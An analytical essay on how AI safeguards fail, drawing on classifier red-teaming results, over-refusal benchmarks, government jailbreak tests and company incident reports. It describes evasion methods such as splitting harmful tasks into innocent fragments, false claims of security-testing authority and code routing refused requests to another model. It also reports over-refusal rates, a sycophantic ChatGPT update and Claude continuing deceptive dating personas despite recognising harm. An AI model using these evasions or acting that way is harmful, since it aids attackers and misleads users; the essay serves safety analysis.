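*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system Anthropic first described in 2025 was hard to deploy because it required 23 per cent more computing and refused 0.38 per cent of requests from real users. It also used separate classifiers to check the user's message and the model's answer, and the one checking the answer did not receive the message. Attackers could therefore get the model to phrase its answer so that it seemed harmless without the question.

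The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. It worked better but needed more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer.

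To compare the systems, the researchers asked red-teamers to find a single method for extracting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of criteria for each question. The grading instructions in the original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), include technical depth and whether an answer offers concrete steps. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards. An attack was classed as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

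| System | Computing overhead (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is lower than 0.38 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set the earlier systems' thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They fixed the refusal rates in advance because any developer can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. Fewer successful attacks at the same refusal rate mean that the new classifiers are better at separating harmful from harmless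 conversations.

The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers found only one vulnerability in it. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would produce one or none by chance. The researchers also changed the payments and questions between rounds, so participants had different incentives. Stronger evidence is that nobody in the programme found a method that answered all eight questions in the required detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. But nobody in the programme had found such a method against the two-classifier system either, and experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

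Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a test of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. Recording an incident only as "bypassed" would not distinguish a jailbreak that produced expert instructions from one that produced nonsense.

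An analyst can't judge a classifier's threshold without knowing what happens to the cases above it. In the cascade of classifiers, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier. Nearly all of those exchanges must be harmless, since the system ends up refusing only 0.05 per cent. The probe would be badly miscalibrated if it refused them itself, but it just triggers a second check, so its errors use only a little computing time.

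The 0.05 per cent figure includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate must be lower, but some users may be wrongly refused more often than the average. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that biologists and chemists would be refused more often than most users.

### Measuring over-refusal

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives a typical example of over-refusal, in which a model won't tell a player how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless queries that look dangerous. XSTest (2024) contains 250 queries written by hand, and OR-Bench (2025) contains 80,000 in ten categories. The XSTest paper found that a main cause of over-refusal was an excessive response to particular words.

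Models have since improved on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened six models and found that they refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the XSTest prompts. They refused 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts designed to be harder. These results don't show whether developers fixed the general problem and left the harder cases, or trained their models on prompts like those in the old tests.

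The same paper shows that a single refusal rate can mislead people about which safeguard is refusing. A refusal may come from a classifier that checks the request, from the model itself or from a filter on its output. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent. The classifier therefore caused about three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Someone who saw only the 23.6 per cent total might retrain the model, which would leave most of the refusals in place.

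Results also depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared searching for typical phrases such as "I cannot" with using LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard-3 usually gave lower figures for models with additional training, which is unsurprising because a polite refusal to answer a harmless question is safe text. So the paper uses LlamaGuard-3 to count successful attacks and phrase-matching to count over-refusals. A study that used one method for both could miss refusals and wrongly report that a model was well calibrated.

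*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and found that stating a legal authority could make them refuse more often. It also cites a cybersecurity study that found the same effect when users said they had explicit authorisation. One possible explanation is that attackers often claim to be professionals, so the models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. A filter that receives only text cannot check these claims, so liars will bypass it if it accepts them all, and people whose work depends on an answer will be refused if it accepts none.

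### Government tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart for certain kinds of request. According to Davies, the earlier model took about ten minutes to jailbreak with an attack that was already public, and the later one took more than seven hours. The institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

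More recent tests show similar limits. In 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Someone classifying a later incident would need to know which version of the safeguards was running.

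The time taken to jailbreak a model is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged, and it depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful requests. Davies attributed the difference to companies investing specifically in protection against a small set of dangers.

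A ten-minute jailbreak of that kind should be labeled both "bypassed" and "missing". Assuming the model would have refused the plain request, the attacker bypassed its refusal training. But if the company had installed a dedicated classifier only for biology, a comparable classifier for the other harm was missing. That doesn't settle whether the company should have built one, and it could reasonably answer that it had prioritized the safeguards whose failure would kill the most people.

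Models with open weights present a different problem, because anyone can download them, remove any filters and train away refusals. One response is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this was effective in models that work with proteins, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training by the user). A user who puts the missing knowledge back has disabled the safeguard, but it may be hard to say whether they did so without authority. The answer could depend on the licence, which makes "bypassed" partly a legal judgement.

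### From error rates to real incidents

Experiments like these measure error rates under known conditions, such as how often a particular filter misses a particular set of disguised requests or how many harmless prompts it blocks. Because researchers choose the requests, the experiments can't show how common each kind of failure is.

In the example with one million conversations, all 100 people with a harmful purpose used a disguise. If only 20 of them did, the higher threshold would produce 18 miscalibrations and about 11 bypasses, instead of 18 and 54. Miscalibration's share of the misses would rise from a quarter to more than 60 per cent only because fewer people tried to hide their purpose, with the same classifier, threshold and disguise. No laboratory experiment can measure how many people try to hide their purpose.

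Over-refusal rates are equally hard to transfer from benchmarks to real use. The classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the hard OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5, while Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. The models and safeguards differ, but much of the gap is probably because researchers selected the OR-Bench prompts for looking dangerous, and people rarely ask such questions.

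Misuse reports from companies describe real users, but their bias differs from that of experiments, because a company can only report what it caught. Anthropic's reports are among the most detailed, and the company says its latest one covers the most notable and novel activity it has found rather than typical misuse. Such reports can show that a kind of failure happens, but they are no better than experiments for estimating what share of failures it makes up.

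### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. It believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack.

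The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude carried out these tasks without information about their wider purpose.

The false claim makes this a bypass of Claude's refusal training, because Claude had to decide whether to help based on the operators' false description. Anthropic doesn't report what happened when someone asked openly for help with espionage, but it says the operators had to convince Claude before it would take part, so calling this a bypass seems safe.

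None of the three labels fits Anthropic's monitoring. It was in place and correctly detected the campaign because of the sustained activity, but only after the group had broken into some networks.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate operations spread over many accounts or sessions. Better classifiers might recognise more of the individual tasks. The detection and investigation methods are aimed at the whole campaign, which checking each task separately could not have revealed.

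### When every request looks harmless

When a user splits a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests, the incident can be described in two ways. It can be called a bypass, because the user withheld the purpose that would have led to a refusal, which is as effective as lying about it. It can also be described as a failure without deception, because each request was exactly what it appeared to be, but the safeguard assessed requests one at a time when the harm lay in their combination.

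What a classifier can detect depends heavily on whether it scores requests one at a time or all of an account's requests together. Suppose a harmful project consists of 50 requests, each only slightly suspicious, with a mean score of 0.5 on the scale used earlier, where harmless requests have a mean of 0. The operator can check each request against the threshold of 3.09, or add up the account's 50 scores and set a threshold for the total.

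| What the operator checks | Harmful projects flagged | Harmless accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each request separately | 21% | 5% |
| The total of 50 requests | 67% | 0.1% |

Checking the total catches three times as many harmful projects and flags far fewer harmless accounts, because random variation partly cancels out over 50 requests while small, steady increases in the suspicion scores add up. The standard deviation of the total is √50, or about 7.1, and the mean total for a harmful project is 25. The calculation assumes that the scores vary independently and that harmless users have no steady tendency towards suspicious requests. Professional security testers do have this tendency, so checking totals would flag many of them too.

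The user's intention is one way to choose between the two explanations. Engineers routinely break large jobs into small pieces, so dividing the work isn't evidence of evasion by itself. If the user divided it to hide its purpose, and the safeguard would have blocked the combined request, the safeguard was bypassed. If the user divided it for ordinary reasons, a check on single requests had nothing to detect, and the analyst should ask whether a check on the user's whole account was missing or set wrongly.

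Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains cases of both kinds. One user in Iran built malware and a fake login page with free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into fragments across later, smaller sessions. This comes close to an experiment because the same user's open requests provide a comparison. The fragments that succeeded look like bypasses, while the openly malicious requests that Claude accepted were miscalibrations. Anthropic gives no success rate for the fragments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

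An even clearer case of bypass involved a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons. Its members hid what their software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong.

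Procurement for the Russian defence industry fits the bypass label less well. A user had Claude find suppliers and draft requests for quotes and tender documents. Anthropic describes these requests as "individually mundane", but buying goods involves many small messages whether or not the buyer is evading sanctions. The emails concealed the final customer from suppliers, but not necessarily from Claude, which also helped the user write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way round European trade controls. The published account does not say whether Anthropic had a safeguard that checked those briefings for sanctions evasion. If it did, the safeguard was miscalibrated, because it gave the wrong verdict on an accurate description. Otherwise, the safeguard was missing.

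The same report describes a company in China that used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people who thought the service was fully human. Anthropic says the deception was not visible inside any exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. But it also says the personas were instructed never to reveal that they were automated. Part of the deception was therefore in the text Claude received, even if companion apps often have similar instructions.

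In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued in character. Its refusal training was miscalibrated in those conversations. For the rest, the more useful safeguard to judge is a check on the customer running the apps, who could be identified by patterns across accounts even when each chat looked normal. One operation can therefore involve two kinds of failure, one within individual conversations and one across accounts.

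Sometimes users needed no elaborate strategy. In operations linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude refused one request for a report on suppressing unrest but complied after further prompting. In another case it complied over many sessions without any intervention. The safeguard in the first case is best classed as bypassed if the user disguised the request the second time, and as miscalibrated if the user just asked again. Anthropic does not describe the second attempt in enough detail to tell.

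### Classifiers that worked as designed

Five cases of biological research in the September report are the hardest to classify. Anthropic withholds the researchers' identities and does not say that they intended harm, so these may not have been incidents at all. The researchers or the services they used did bypass one safeguard, Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. The state of the biological classifiers is much less clear.

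Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, in projects that could lead either to medicines or to harmful agents. The work went largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was "by design", because the classifier was meant to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. By that standard, the classifier worked as intended. A critic could argue that the standard was too narrow, and that the classifier was miscalibrated because it had the wrong target. Both views are defensible, and choosing between them means deciding how much legitimate science to obstruct.

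Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot solve this problem alone. An honest researcher and a dishonest one may send identical text, so their requests get the same score and no threshold can separate them. Anthropic proposes special programmes that would give verified users access to the riskier capabilities, with verification supplying information that the text lacks. Tripod Beta's label "inadequate" fits such a classifier better than "miscalibrated", because the classifier may be as accurate as any text classifier can be.

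Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic had judged from earlier tests that models of that generation could not give sophisticated researchers meaningful help with dangerous work. In MORT's terms, this missing safeguard was an assumed risk, because the company had analysed the danger and accepted it. Anthropic estimates that the models' help was mainly clerical.

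In the remaining virus case involving a blocked request, Anthropic's classifier worked as intended, stopping every exchange about a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developers responded by routing requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. They bypassed Claude's refusal training by misdescribing the routing code as a way to reduce over-refusal, and Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic's report does not describe the competitor's safeguards, so it is unclear whether any were missing.

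## Company accounts of chatbot failures

When a company explains a failure of its own chatbot, it often describes the safeguard too, including what it checked, who approved it and what staff changed afterwards. Incident databases usually lack these details, and companies' misuse reports mostly describe what users did. But a company has an interest in how its account reads, so it is useful to check the account against court documents, regulators' statements and press reports.

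### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

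A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

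For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone. But if user ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.8, even though nobody has changed the main signal or decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The new model did well on automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

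The missing safeguard was a launch test for sycophancy, and OpenAI had reason to include one before the release. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. Staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

The best alternative is to call the launch decision miscalibrated, because the people who approved the update knew about the testers' doubts but gave the favourable numbers more weight. A sycophancy test might not have changed their minds, since OpenAI was then using its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. Still, a bad score would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that the tone was off, so "missing" seems the better label. To fix both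 safeguards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user metrics look good.

The trial with users had a different weakness. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, much the same kinds of approval that had pushed the model towards flattery in training. A flattering model would probably do well in such a trial, however many users took part. The US Department of Energy advises checking whether barriers are independent of one another. That advice applies here because the same bias affected both the training and the test meant to catch its effects.

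### Long conversations and underrated severity

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, describes how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress. ChatGPT's safeguards included training the model to withhold self-harm instructions and direct people to crisis services, and classifiers that block answers contrary to that training. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer, so ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also said the classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity.

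The classifier problem is almost purely one of miscalibration, because the classifier received the text but rated it as less serious than it was. OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds, but this would not help much if the classifier ranked some dangerous answers below trivial ones.

The weakening of safeguards over long conversations fits "broke down" better than any of the three main categories. The model's rule was the same at the hundredth message as at the first, and the model applied it correctly at the start. This could also be called miscalibration, because the model had the whole conversation available and still reached the wrong verdict, but a developer using that label would look for a fault in the rule, when the problem is that the model stops following it. A model could score perfectly on tests of short exchanges and still have this problem.

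Someone labelling an individual death might choose "bypassed" instead. OpenAI published its post while facing a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a news article reposted by aggregoctt, the suit alleges that Raine got round the protections by giving a false purpose for his questions, and that ChatGPT had suggested doing so. Giving a false purpose is normally a bypass. But if ChatGPT suggested it, the exception was already part of how the model made decisions, and an exception that anyone can claim looks more like a badly drawn rule. The article also links the weakness to OpenAI's decision in February to relax its restrictions on role-play and fiction. OpenAI's post mentions neither point.

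*AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm, and that Texas filed a separate suit on 23 October. These allegations do not establish which safeguard failed in any particular conversation.

OpenAI has reported large improvements since. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent. *Our commitment to community safety* says the company improved how ChatGPT recognises subtle warning signs across long conversations. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which carry relevant context from one chat to another. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39 per cent in cases involving suicide and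 self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others.

The summaries provide a safeguard that was missing in August 2025, when OpenAI was still researching how to protect people across separate chats. They can also introduce a new kind of failure. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluation, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary gives the model a false description of the user, and the model may then respond badly because of that error rather than because of poor judgement.

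### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade some descriptions of children under 13 in sexual terms. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the rules.

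The safeguard here, a written rule on conversations with children, was miscalibrated because it set the limit in the wrong place. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them. He also said that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, although the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. On this account, Meta had a sound general policy and a faulty working document. The working document is the better basis for a label because people used it when they trained the chatbots.

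The best alternative explanation is that Meta's leaders wanted looser rules and nobody made a mistake. Internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against Meta became public in January 2026. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story, describes safety staff objecting in early 2024 to companion chatbots designed for romantic and sexual interaction. According to a summary of a meeting that February, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots.

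The messages are stronger evidence about the parental controls than about the passage on children. Staff had asked for the controls and somebody with authority apparently refused, so their absence was a decision rather than an oversight. Under the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, this would count as an assumed risk if Meta had analysed the danger first. The meeting summary is less clear, because it mentions racier conversations for adults. None of the messages came from Zuckerberg himself. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and noted that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. A list of approvals also does not prove that each person had read every example in a document of more than 200 pages.

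Meta lost the case, but the judgment does not settle who chose the written rules. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, based mostly on evidence about Facebook and Instagram in general. In August a judge found that Meta's platforms had also contributed to a public nuisance. The chatbot orders in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) rest on whether Meta should have foreseen misuse.

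The judge noted that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended, even though it had argued at length that teenagers often circumvent its age checks. The court held that such misuse was "reasonably expected". The label "bypassed" may accurately describe a case where a teenager gives a false age to reach an adult chatbot, but a company that knows teenagers lie about their age cannot use the label to show that the failure was unforeseeable.

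In October 2025 Meta announced the kind of controls its staff had wanted in 2024. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, promised that parents would be able to turn off their children's one-to-one chats with AI characters. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software flagged as possible minors.

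The New Mexico court then ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such interactions with minors. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*. New Mexico's attorney general complained that a later settlement with other states did not include a similar ban, according to Security Affairs' *Meta to Pay Up to $18B Over Teen Social Media Use*. The protection therefore depended more on Meta's own policy outside New Mexico.

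### OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police

On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling the police. OpenAI also confirmed that staff had considered referring the account to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

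It is unclear whether this was an AI incident, since O'Leary's letter does not describe the conversations or indicate that ChatGPT helped with the attack. But the referral process was a safeguard against violence by users, and an analyst can judge it whether or not this counts as an AI incident.

The process was miscalibrated. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. This suggests that the problem was the old rule rather than how reviewers interpreted it. Hindsight may have made the conversations look more alarming in February than they had in June. However, OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so the shooting was probably not the only reason for the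 change.

If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, another safeguard may have been missing, namely a review of old bans under the new criteria. The account was already closed, and O'Leary does not mention any such review. A company that decides its threshold was too high has a list of the people it assessed under the old one and could review the most serious cases again.

"Bypassed" is the best alternative label, because the shooter had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the police named her, according to a Canadian Press report in the Lethbridge Herald (2026). She had bypassed a system meant to stop banned users from returning, which OpenAI promised to strengthen. But that system could only have kept her off ChatGPT. A referral would have given the police a chance to intervene, although nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

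The threshold was also a deliberate policy. OpenAI had said in its August 2025 post that it might refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. A lower threshold leads to more police visits to people who would never have hurt anyone, so the old rule could have been a defensible compromise and still have failed in this case.

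*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that brings cases against technology companies, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some reportedly wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The reported disagreement makes it harder to argue that the danger became visible only afterwards, but it doesn't show that the employees who wanted to call the police were applying the company's rule correctly.

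O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, objected that OpenAI had not yet produced a plan for meeting its new commitments, and argued for legal duties that a regulator could enforce. A company can raise or lower a voluntary threshold, and the public may learn its current level only after another attack.

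### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with false claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

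The safeguard was xAI's review process for changes to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the process "was circumvented in this incident". By the company's account, the safeguard was bypassed, because an employee avoided an existing review that covered the change.

"Missing" is the more useful label here, even if "bypassed" is accurate, because xAI lacked a stronger safeguard. It promised extra measures to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt on their own, which implies that at least one of them previously could. Like the code freeze in the Replit case, xAI's review worked only if people chose to follow it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February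 2025. That incident gave xAI reason to know that its review could be avoided, so expecting a technical barrier by May does not rely on hindsight.

The label "bypassed" is accurate only if the change was unauthorized, as xAI said, and outsiders cannot check that. xAI did not reveal who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If someone with the power to approve the change made or ordered it, the label would be wrong, because the review would have been set aside with authority. No public evidence shows that this happened. Grok described its own instructions, but a chatbot's account of its prompt is unreliable.

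xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported. Outsiders can now compare the published instructions with the chatbot's behaviour, but they cannot confirm that the published version is the one running. DiResta, in *We’re all trying to find the guy who did this*, warned that publication might prove to be "transparency theater", and called for audit trails and for disclosure whenever a company manually adjusts a model's behaviour in response to news or an executive's decision. An audit trail that showed who changed the prompt, and with whose approval, would settle the question of authority.

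### Grok's edited images

Around the turn of 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Some of the images sexualised children. According to Computer Weekly, the research organisation AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53 per cent of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81 per cent appeared to be women. These figures do not measure how many people were harmed, because clothing alone does not show who had agreed to the edit.

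X first blamed its users. On 3 January its safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal images could lose their accounts and face legal consequences, but it announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 14 January the company announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to DW. TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* quotes Musk attributing the problem to "user requests" and to times when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected".

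Of Musk's two explanations, hacking would count as a bypass, while ordinary requests that succeed point to a missing safeguard. The evidence favours a missing safeguard, because Grok only began refusing plainly worded requests for such edits in the week of the announcement. Some users may also have disguised requests to get past stricter filters, but plain requests were enough for the edits that caused most of the outcry.

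The best alternative explanation is miscalibration. Grok may have had a filter that blocked nudity but allowed swimwear, and outsiders cannot rule this out without knowing which filters were running. But extending the filter to swimwear would be a crude fix, because a picture of someone in a bikini is harmless if the person agreed to it. The harm comes from the lack of consent, which a filter cannot detect from the image. A limit on editing pictures of real people would address this harm best, and X's new measures partly provide one.

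People also had a legal reason to expect protection before the images spread. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that X had not assessed the risks before building Grok into its service, a point central to the case against X under the EU's Digital Services Act. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* that it was investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced those risks. Opening the investigation did not establish that X had broken the law.

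Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), began a formal investigation into X on 12 January and continued it after the company announced its changes, because it still wanted to know what had gone wrong. X could face a penalty of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*. In February, Ofcom set out limits on how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots, so a legal duty that covers images shared on X may not cover every way of producing them.

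The repair had a similar gap. In tests published by TechYes, reporters could still create revealing images of a person on the evening of X's announcement, using the separate Grok app and a free account. The new block applied to the Grok account on X, so the reporters had not bypassed it. The safeguard was still missing from the app, which was another ordinary way to cause the same harm.

### Was the rule a mistake or a choice?

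An early case shows that a safeguard's criteria can be miscalibrated without being too permissive. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Nazi era. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests, a problem that more restriction would have made worse.

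In the Gemini case, choice and error are easy to separate, because Google chose to show a variety of people but nobody there seems to have wanted historically false pictures. They are much harder to separate in the Meta case, because the disputed passage explicitly described the unwanted behaviour and marked it as acceptable. Someone could have written that passage carelessly, but it could not have been a side effect of some other decision.

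Senator Edward Markey's office published a letter accusing Meta of leaving its rules in place until the Reuters report made them public. Meta says it removed the passages slightly earlier, after Reuters had sent questions. Either way, the company acted after a journalist took an interest. That is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because an unnoticed mistake would also survive until somebody pointed it out. Records of managers overruling objections are better evidence, and Meta's messages about parental controls are an example.

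X's January measures also suggest that the company deliberately chose what to restrict. Besides the general block on edits, X introduced geoblocking, which restricts some image generation according to the user's location. X can therefore allow a request in one country and block the same request in another, although the effect on the person in the photograph is the same. The criterion for geoblocking seems to be what local law forbids, and X could fairly say that the rule works as intended.

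The word "miscalibrated" is awkward for rules like these because it suggests an instrument that has drifted from its proper setting. If leaders chose the setting, they may reverse any correction engineers make. People can also easily mistake a disagreement about values for an error in the rule. A privacy advocate and a victim's parent may want different thresholds for contacting the police, even if they agree on all the facts about how well the threshold works.

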